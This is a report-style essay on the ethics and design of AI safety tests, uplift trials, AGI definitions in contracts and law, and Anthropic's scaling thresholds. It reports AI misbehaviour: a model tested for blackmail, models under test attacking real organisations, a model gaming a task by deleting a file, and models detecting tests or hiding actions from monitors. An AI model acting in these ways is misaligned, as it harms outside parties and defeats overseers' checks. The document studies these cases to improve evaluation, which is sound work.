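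But the users had asked other people for arguments, and no one can examine a false story about surviving rape the way they can examine a reason. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said it also harmed the forum, because members may no longer trust that they are talking to people. Debriefing can't restore that trust and may spread the distrust.

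A commenter on the Retraction Watch article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that researchers who can't reveal a particular deception can still ask people whether they accept that type of deception. The Zurich researchers could have asked the forum whether it would allow hidden AI posts for research at some point. The commenter expected most members to refuse. That seems a good reason not to run the experiment there, but it doesn't seem to justify not asking. Velez and colleagues got consent of roughly this kind, although "persuasive information" is a vague description of a chatbot secretly instructed to argue with its user.

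### Teaching novices dangerous skills

Other trials measure how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Researchers compare people who have AI help with people using only ordinary tools such as web search. Consent alone can't justify such a trial, because most of the danger is to other people. A participant may willingly learn how to grow a dangerous virus, and will still know how after the debriefing.

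In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend safe proxy tasks, which require similar abilities but don't produce the harmful result. For example, novices could try to grow a harmless microbe instead of a dangerous one. Success at the proxy may not predict success at the real task, so Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check first how well a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks.

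A trial too small to give an answer is also hard to justify, since it takes people's time and exposes them to risk for little benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing trials, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had problems such as too few participants or no control group. They recommend that trials have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. To meet this standard, researchers would need about 80 people in each group if AI help raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, and about 470 if it raised the rate from 1% to 5%. The rarer success is without AI, the more people have to attempt the task, so it becomes more important to choose a harmless one.

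### Harm to red-teamers

Red-teamers try to make a system produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the problem. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists violence, self-harm and bias among the areas tested. Red-teamers may work on early versions of a model without safety protections, and they record their prompts, the model's responses and how harmful those responses were.

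Red-teaming resembles content moderation, which has left some people with lasting psychological harm. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Moderators review abusive material, but red-teamers also have to write it. To test how a chatbot responds to child grooming, someone may have to play the groomer for an hour. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) treats this as a workplace safety problem and looks for solutions in jobs with similar strains, such as acting, where performers have routines for stepping out of a disturbing role.

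Companies choose red-teamers partly for their backgrounds, which can make the strain worse. Someone who knows what abuse of their own ethnic group sounds like is well placed to test for it, but is also most likely to be hurt by it. Red-teamers should therefore consent to the specific kind of material they will work with, and be able to refuse a topic without losing pay. Employers can also limit hours, pay for counselling and make sure confidentiality agreements don't stop anyone from talking to a therapist.

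Automation can reduce the exposure. Ahmad and colleagues describe a mixed method in which people write a first set of attacks by hand and software generates many more. Other software can grade some of the answers. People still have to find new kinds of attack and check the grading.

### Could the system be a test subject too?

The system under test goes through everything the red-teamer invents. Most people assume that this doesn't matter, because nobody is there to be hurt. The case for taking the possibility seriously has five steps:

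1. If a being can suffer, or has interests of its own, then how people treat it matters morally.
2. There is a realistic chance that some AI systems are like this, or soon will be.
3. People should take reasonable precautions when there is a realistic chance that their actions will harm such a being.
4. Some tests would be bad for a system with interests, for example because they threaten, abuse or deceive it.
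5. So testers should take reasonable precautions on behalf of the systems they test.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for the second and third steps in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, though they don't claim that any is now. They think a system might matter morally because it is conscious or because it has robust agency, which is roughly the ability to set and pursue goals based on its own beliefs and desires. They recommend that companies acknowledge the issue, start to assess their systems and prepare policies.

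Anthropic published a welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, and has assessed later models too. Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks when it had a choice, and it showed what the company called apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. Anthropic then let the model end persistently abusive conversations in its chat app, but said it was highly uncertain whether the model had any moral status.

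Sceptics reply that such a model would show apparent distress even if it felt nothing. It learned to write from people, who write in a distressed way when someone abuses them, and its developer then trained it to turn down harmful requests. Some philosophers and scientists also think that consciousness requires a living body. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that research on AI welfare was premature and dangerous because it would encourage people to believe that machines are conscious and campaign for their rights.

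The point about training is a strong objection to relying on what models write about themselves. It applies equally to a model that denies having feelings, since developers can train that answer too. The objection therefore leaves the second step about as uncertain as before, and how much a tester should do for a model depends mainly on what would be lost by doing it. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation loses almost nothing. Giving up a test that could reveal whether a model would sabotage its developer might put many people at risk, and a small chance of distress seems a poor reason to do so.

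Asking the model for its consent wouldn't help much, because the developer has shaped the answer and rewording the question may change it. Research on animals is a better guide, because animals can't consent either. Review committees ask whether researchers could replace the animals, use fewer of them or cause less suffering. Similarly, testers could end a distressing scenario once they have the data they need, and run it 300 times rather than 10,000 if 300 is enough.

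### Lying to a system under test

Many safety tests depend on deception. In one that Anthropic used in 2025, a model worked for an invented company and read emails showing that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. The testers wanted to see whether the model would blackmail the executive. If they had told it that the executive didn't exist, they would have learned very little about what it would do to a real one.

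If models have no interests, this deception doesn't wrong them, but it can still harm people. The Zurich researchers used a model to profile Reddit users and told it, falsely, that the users had "provided informed consent" and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. This removed a reason for the model to refuse. Models that often encounter invented scenarios may also come to treat real ones as invented. In the July 2026 incidents, Claude models attacked real organisations partly because they explained away evidence that their targets were real.

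Developers may also one day need a model to believe them. Suppose a company wants a model to report its own mistakes and promises not to punish it for doing so. If the model has learned from many transcripts that its developers invent situations to catch it misbehaving, it has little reason to trust the promise.

Debriefing doesn't solve the problem of deception. Testers can easily tell a model the truth at the end of a scenario, but many models won't remember it in the next conversation. If the developer later trains a new model on the transcript, that model may learn to trust its developers' explanations, but it will also learn what their tests look like.

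Bok's compromise seems more promising. Testers can tell a model in advance that some of its situations will be staged, without saying which. Anthropic does something like this in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. The company writes there that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against the need to test it in artificial scenarios. Shops do much the same when they tell staff that some customers will be inspectors. The warning doesn't spoil the inspection as long as the staff can't pick out the inspectors, and it may improve how they treat other customers.

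The comparison fails if the model can tell which cases are staged. It could then behave well only in those, and a warning that some cases are staged gives it a reason to look for differences. It could be worse if the model mistakes a real hospital for a staged one, because it may then be careless. Testers could reduce that risk by telling models to treat a case as real whenever they are unsure.

Testers could also set aside one channel, such as a marked message, in which they never lie. They would use it for promises and real emergencies, and anything outside it could be staged. This would work only if outsiders could not forge the mark and testers never used the channel in a staged scenario, even to find out whether the model trusts it.

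## What contracts, laws and company policies use in place of AGI

A contract, law or company policy has to specify which test results call for which actions. For almost seven years, one of the AI industry's most valuable contracts used the term "AGI" for this.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its definition of AGI, based on economically valuable work, is almost the same as the one in OpenAI's charter, according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

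According to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), its board had the power to determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover an AGI system. VentureBeat reported that the board had six members in 2023. They could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable product by applying a definition that doesn't specify which jobs AGI must do, which workers it must outperform or by how much. The clause presumably had a purpose beyond bargaining, because OpenAI's charter promises to use AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power, and keeping AGI out of a commercial licence would have been one way to keep that promise.

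A 2023 agreement reportedly set a profit threshold for AGI. The Information, a technology news site, saw documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to these, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Neither party to the agreement has published this figure. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to the work-based definition rather than a replacement for it.

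Accountants can count past profits, but the reported wording refers to the ability to generate $100 billion in profits, which somebody would have to forecast. Profit also depends on competition. If three companies built equally capable systems and undercut each other's prices, each system might never earn $100 billion, even if it could do most paid work.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft gave an independent expert panel the final say on whether AGI had been reached, but they also made less depend on its verdict. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so the clause would no longer keep AGI out of Microsoft's hands. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights would still end when the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then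 or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't specify who would choose the panel or what evidence it would need.

The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" only two months earlier. In February 2026, a joint statement on OpenAI's website confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed.

Two months later the companies dropped the trigger. Under terms Microsoft (2026) published in April, its licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The dates are easy to check, and neither company can gain by arguing about whether a model counts as AGI. When Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September that he thought the company had reached AGI, no payment depended on whether he was right. Under the October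 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have required a panel to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified, with billions of dollars at stake and no published test.

Fixed dates work here because Microsoft and OpenAI mainly needed to know who would pay whom and for how long. Fixed dates would be a poor basis for safety rules, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous.

### Compute and revenue in law

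Legislators have mostly relied on countable quantities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the usual first filter for deciding which models need further oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

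A common rule of thumb for a language model's initial training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. That is three times the European line and under a third of the Californian one.

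Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. A poor harness or a model that holds back can't lower the estimate. But compute measures what went into a model rather than what it can do. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, while its training compute stayed the same. Raman and colleagues add that nobody has standardised how to measure compute.

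Compute thresholds also go out of date. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, and producing a worrying ability takes 10^26 operations in 2026. It would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. A model could then have the ability and still fall below even the European threshold. Legislators would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering models with that ability, but they would probably have to raise it to keep covering only the leading models, because developers keep spending more on training.

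Revenue is an even weaker guide to danger, because a well-funded start-up can train a leading model before it sells anything. Under California's two-part rule, such a company would avoid the heaviest duties however capable its model was. The main use of a revenue threshold is to spare small companies the cost of compliance, which is reasonable.

A law could instead limit risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Raman and colleagues cite an argument for this but warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe vary widely. If a regulator tolerated a one in 1,000 chance of some disaster, and competent estimates ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the regulator could defend ruling the risk either acceptable or too high.

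### Capability thresholds

Company safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of a specific ability that trigger protective measures. These became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies committed to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A higher threshold applies to models that can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Another threshold covers models that are relied on so heavily and have so much access that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences.

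These thresholds are more directly related to danger than compute is, and more specific than AGI. A model could meet the first one and still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation. But their wording leaves room for dispute, such as over how much help is "significant". Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. A capability is also only a rough guide to harm, which depends on safeguards and on who uses the model. Raman and colleagues object that company policies concentrate on catastrophic misuse and neglect slower harms such as large-scale discrimination, which may come from ordinary abilities.

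### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI that automates research, because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner. One of the two ways to meet it is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This resembles OpenAI's definition of AGI, but it specifies the workers, the work and the price.

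The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires all of the following:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is higher of the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computers.
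3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Twice the rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which is equivalent to having 3 × 3 = 9 times as much compute. A company progressing at twice the rate would gain a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a single year.

This is a demanding standard. In an ordinary year, compute and efficiency each improve by a factor of 3, for a total of 9. Suppose AI doubled the pace of efficiency gains, so that efficiency improved by a factor of 9 a year while compute still grew by a factor of 3. The total would be 27, or a year and a half's ordinary progress. To reach 81, or two years' progress, efficiency would have to improve by a factor of 27, three times its usual pace. Making every researcher twice as productive might not even double the pace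 of efficiency gains, since some experiments have to wait for computers.

Anthropic's view of its own position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's securities filing. On October 26 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

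One day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The evidence from the past was also close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the unredacted report. In the policy's example, that would mean about a 76-fold gain in a year (9^1.97) instead of an 81-fold one. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to matter. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

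### When a company can't rule a threshold out

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed lighter safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. The company had to argue that the model was safe enough, and had to apply the stronger safeguards if its tests were inconclusive. This rule makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution.

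Another reason not to wait for proof is that both evidence and security take time. Suppose an acceleration takes six months to show up in test results and better security takes a year to build. A company that starts building only when the results are clear will be unprotected for the first eighteen months of the acceleration. If a forecast leads it to start six months before the acceleration, it will be unprotected for only the first six. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", measurements that change only after the thing they measure has changed.

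Aguilera Briones points out that false alarms are acceptable when a definition triggers protective action, but not when it settles rights between parties, as in a contract. An unnecessary security upgrade wastes some money, but an unjustified declaration of AGI under the old clause could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars.

Acting on expectation leaves the decision to the company's judgement. Anthropic hasn't named the future models it has in mind, or said how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR reports that Anthropic's redactions also cover forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore can't tell a careful forecast from a guess. A less careful company could use the same freedom to predict no acceleration and do nothing.

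A company that declares it has met its own threshold creates work for itself, which is some evidence of good faith. But investors may like to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its research, so Anthropic's announcement was not clearly against its interests.

Judgement is probably unavoidable, because even a rule that requires proof needs somebody to decide what counts as proof. It matters more whether anyone else can examine the reasoning and what the company must do once it reaches a verdict. Anthropic's policy now requires risk reports that explain its reasoning, with outside review. Meeting the research threshold commits the company to plans such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, but it doesn't commit the company to stop. The policy recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry, including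 against attackers backed by the most capable states and against a company's own chief executive, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new policy, reports that many outsiders think the company has broken its earlier commitments, because it no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has already released one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, managers need the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, both part of Anthropic's own governance, when a decision to proceed rests partly on how little Anthropic would add to the risk other developers have already created.

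### Auditing a definition

Aguilera Briones proposes that anyone who uses a definition of AGI in a public decision should first find out who wrote it, who has a material interest in the verdict on whether a system meets it, who certifies that verdict, which outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise the definition. This audit doesn't produce a score, and a definition isn't wrong just because its author profits from it. The questions also work for thresholds that don't mention AGI.

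| Question | AGI clause, October 2025 | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | OpenAI and Microsoft | State legislature | Anthropic |
| Who gains? | OpenAI from a yes, Microsoft from a no | Developers that stay below the lines | Anthropic saves work with a no, but a yes may attract investors |
| Who certifies? | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies | Developers count their own compute and revenue | Anthropic |
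| Who can check? | The panel | State attorney general and courts | Outside reviewers of its risk reports |
| Who can revise it? | The two companies | State legislature | Anthropic |

The audit shows one weakness of Anthropic's threshold, which is that outside review is the only independent check on it. Anthropic wrote the threshold, decides whether it has been met and can change it. The audit also shows why the 2025 panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI's board decide alone.

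But an independent panel can't supply a missing definition. Aguilera Briones also rates definitions on five technical criteria, including whether competent people would agree on a test's result, and gives the charter's definition the middle rating, "partial", on all five. By contrast, independent accountants could have certified whether actual profits had reached the reported $100 billion figure, but that would have been little evidence of how generally capable the system was. An audit of who controls a definition is therefore useful only alongside a check of its construct validity.

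Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that import definitions from foreign companies along with their technology. A government can store its data at home and still regulate "high-risk AI" by someone else's idea of risk. If a country writes its own definition, a ministry or a favoured local company can still bend it to its interests, so the audit also applies to domestic authors. Nobody has yet tested whether different auditors reach the same findings, and the audit gives no rule for weighing a conflict of interest against technical quality.

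A more basic objection is that governance never needed the word "AGI", so auditing its definitions has little point. The coverage rules in the European, Californian and New York laws don't depend on it, and neither does Anthropic's research threshold. Microsoft and OpenAI removed it from their contract and remained partners. Aguilera Briones accepts part of this objection and limits the argument to decisions that depend on AGI itself. Research on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can continue without the label.

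The objection seems right about most safety rules, which can refer directly to the ability that causes concern. The audit is still useful because "systemic risk" and "dramatic acceleration" also affect payments and duties, and somebody chose the thresholds for those terms. Some promises still depend on AGI. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned" and safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's newer principles put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). If a competitor asked OpenAI to keep the promise today, the two would have to agree on what AGI is, whether the competitor was close to building it, and whether OpenAI had already built it.

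## Designing tests of dangerous capabilities

The concept of general intelligence is too broad to guide the design of a safety test. A company worried about biological weapons needs to know whether its model would help someone make one, and how much, rather than whether it can do unrelated tasks. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend working backwards from the decision that the result will inform. They all worked at Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular, and they illustrate their method with cyberattacks. It works just as well for a trial of whether AI helps a novice with a harmful task in biology.

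### From a decision to a test

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new model with its ordinary safeguards or add strict ones for biology, which would block more dangerous requests but also frustrate students and researchers. Gekker and colleagues want testers to establish who will read the result, whether it alone will settle the decision, and what period it has to cover. Here, a group of experts will use it to choose safeguards for the next year. If they would add the strict safeguards whatever the result, the company can skip the test.

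The company then describes the threat, in this case a novice with some scientific education who works alone and wants to grow a dangerous virus. Next it looks for the ability that would help this person most. Gekker and colleagues suggest abilities that remove a bottleneck, do the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. Reciting textbook facts probably isn't one of these, because the novice can look them up. Laboratory technique may be, because people usually learn it from a supervisor who can see their mistakes. The company therefore decides to test practical work. Testers who skip this step can measure the wrong thing. For example, several teams have tested models' hacking ability on a student competition that includes puzzles with little connection to security, such as finding a route through a maze.

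The volunteers grow a harmless microbe as a safe proxy for growing a dangerous virus. The proxy has to be hard enough to show whether AI helps. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the procedure, which left AI little room to help. The company can also record how many stages each person completes, so it learns something even if hardly anyone finishes.

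The company randomly assigns volunteers to work with either the model or ordinary tools such as web search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a real eight-week laboratory trial that used this comparison. Both groups received goals but no instructions for reaching them. They worked on the researchers' computers and could read online forums but not post on them. The AI group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off.

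Keeping AI away from the comparison group is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. A company could instead count existing AI as an ordinary tool and compare its new model with that, which is the right way to find out what one release adds. But if ten releases each added three percentage points to novices' success rate, no single release would look dangerous, although together they would add 30. To detect the combined increase, the company has to keep one comparison group without AI.

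Finally, the company decides when to stop the trial and what it will do in response to each possible result. Gekker and colleagues advise settling the threshold during the design phase, because a dispute about it does much more damage once the results are known. Suppose the company decides to add the strict safeguards unless the trial rules out an increase of 20 percentage points or more in novices' success rate. It also fixes the number of participants in advance, because testers who check their data five times and stop at the first result that is significant at the usual 5% level have about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. AISI has released a tool for automated tests that stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough, which is safer than stopping when testers like the result. The company also needs rules for ending the trial early, for example if a participant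 starts asking about real pathogens.

### Measuring uplift

In AI safety, "uplift" usually means the increase in what people can do when they have AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. A simple measure of harmful capability uplift is

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate with ordinary tools.

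If 24 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 14 percentage points. The approximate 95% range is

uplift ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. Here the range runs from about 4 to 24 points. The table shows what the company would conclude from the same success rates in trials of different sizes.

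| People in each group | Uplift | 95% range | Decision under the 20-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | −0.5 to 28.5 | Add strict safeguards |
| 100 | 14 points | 3.8 to 24.2 | Add strict safeguards |
| 400 | 14 points | 8.9 to 19.1 | Ordinary safeguards are enough |

With 50 people in each group, the company could truthfully report no significant uplift, even though the data are compatible with an uplift of 28 points. Many published trials are smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They include one with 30 experts in three groups, which found no significant uplift, and a laboratory trial with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers with such results use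 an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The 20-point rule works in much the same way. It also sensibly puts the burden on the company, which has to pay for a trial big enough to justify avoiding strict safeguards.

If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, a model looks safer than it is. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 24% succeed with it, an uplift of 14 points. If 30% of the comparison group use AI at home and do as well as the AI group, the comparison group's success rate rises to 14.2% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 24%), and the measured uplift falls to 9.8 points.

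Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, which would be 2.4 in the example. Ratios are easy to compare across tasks that testers score differently. But the choice of measure can change which result looks worse, as the scores in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) illustrate. Novices in this study answered biology questions and did computer tasks rather than laboratory work.

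| Test | Score with internet only | Score with AI as well | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

AI's benefit was larger on the virology test when measured as a ratio, and larger on the pathogen test when measured as a difference. On the long-form test, the two groups' scores were statistically similar. Across all the tests, the study reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. This appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose only about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

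The difference is more useful than the ratio for estimating harm. If 1,000 people attempt something dangerous, an uplift of 14 points means 140 more successes, whereas a ratio of 2.4 could mean 14 more or 400 more, depending on how many would have succeeded anyway. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio, which occurs when nobody succeeds without AI, as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. That seems reasonable in a large trial, but with five people in each group, one lucky success would produce the same ratio. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that more people may try because of AI.

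### What a proxy task loses

The attacker in the example would have to do more than grow a harmless microbe. They would also have to obtain a dangerous virus, handle it without falling ill and avoid attracting attention. If novices manage all of that 10% of the time, with or without AI, and success at this part is independent of success at growing the microbe, the uplift for the whole project is 0.24 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.014. That is 1.4 points, a tenth of the 14 points found in the trial.

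If AI also raised success at the untested part from 10% to 30%, the uplift for the whole project would be 0.24 × 0.30 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.062, or 6.2 points. The ratio would be 7.2, three times what the trial found. The trial would then overstate the difference and understate the ratio. A threshold for the proxy task therefore depends on assumptions about everything the proxy leaves out, and the company should state them.

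Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by features such as the expertise and materials it requires, calculating how similar the proxy is to the real task, and checking on other pairs of tasks whether similar proxies predict uplift well. In their worked example, making a harmless protein stands in for planning how to acquire dangerous biological material. They get a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance that the proxy is valid, but they chose the constants behind the 88% for illustration. They also count a proxy as valid if uplift on the two tasks has a correlation of at least 0.25, so a valid proxy could account for as little as about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task. Their features include how reversible a task's effects are and how far those effects could spread, which seems odd because a good proxy should differ from the real task in those respects.

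Written tests may be a particularly poor proxy for laboratory work. Novices with AI did far better on most of the biology questions above, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* describes the benefit at intermediate stages of the eight-week laboratory trial as modest. The tasks and participants differed, which limits the comparison, but it is still a reason not to treat a large gain on written questions as an estimate of what novices could do in a laboratory.

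### Trade-offs

Human trials are slow, so evaluators also test models without human participants, which involves similar choices. Cutting a model off from the internet protects outsiders, but Gekker and colleagues point out that real attackers can use the internet. A connected model, though, may look up a known software flaw when testers want to see whether it can find a new one. Simulations can reveal some dangerous behaviour without exposing outsiders to it. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But models may notice that they are being tested. When AISI ran an AI agent inside an isolated part of its research platform, the agent identified the institute by name, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

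Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. AISI found that models can complete harder tasks with more computing power, so testers who set a tight limit can miss an ability. Testers can also remove a model's tendency to refuse, or train it on the dangerous subject. Each step gives a better idea of what a skilled attacker could achieve, but also creates a system that would be more dangerous if stolen. How far testers should go depends partly on the threat. A lone novice couldn't retrain a company's model, so the company in the example can skip retraining. If it planned to publish the model for anyone to download and modify, skilled attackers could retrain it, and skipping that step would be harder to defend.

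Keeping test tasks private is the best protection against models having been trained on the answers. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract hidden text from a file. It wrote a command and the correct result without opening the file, presumably because the puzzle was in its training data. They suggest that a new task is different enough from an old one if spotting the connection between them is harder than solving the new task, though they admit this is difficult to check.

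Keeping tasks private makes other mistakes harder to catch, however. In another of their examples, a model had to reproduce the contents of a file. It deleted the file and submitted nothing, which earned a nearly perfect score. An outsider who could read the task might have noticed that loophole beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to publish a few sample tasks and let independent reviewers inspect the rest in confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose that national AI institutes keep a secure register where researchers file their plans before collecting data.

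The timing of a test also matters. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. Early testing can catch them, but an unfinished model may lack training or tools that later make it more capable, so a low score soon goes out of date. Repeating an eight-week trial for every version would be impractical. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using cheap benchmark scores to predict uplift, and running a new human trial when the prediction passes a set level. This could eventually save a lot of time, but their list of published trials currently has only nine entries, too few to show which benchmarks predict uplift. A formula based on old models may also fail for much more capable ones.

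### New rules after July 2026

After the incidents of July 2026, in which models under test attacked real organisations, evaluators began to change how they run tests as well as what they measure. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that AISI, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring of tests as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. AISI could then resume most of its testing, though it described this as only the first phase of the work. OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers.

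| Measure | Purpose | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed scope | Tester and developer know which systems the model may affect | OpenAI announced a review |
| Approval for internet access | Somebody has to justify the risk each time | AISI adopted it; OpenAI announced a review |
| Approval for reduced safeguards | Testers switch off only what the question requires | OpenAI announced a review |
| Live monitoring | Staff can step in before harm spreads | AISI adopted it; OpenAI announced a review |
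| Stop conditions | Nobody has to decide under pressure what ends a test | OpenAI announced a review |
| Checks that tasks are solvable | The model has less reason to look for a way round the rules | AISI promised them in August |
| Rules for notifying people | Those affected can protect themselves | OpenAI announced a review |

In AISI's own incident, unsanctioned activity went on for three days before an alert ended it, and that alert came from general security monitoring rather than from anything built to watch the test. Monitoring the test live could have cut most of that time, but live monitoring will work less well if models become better at hiding what they are doing.

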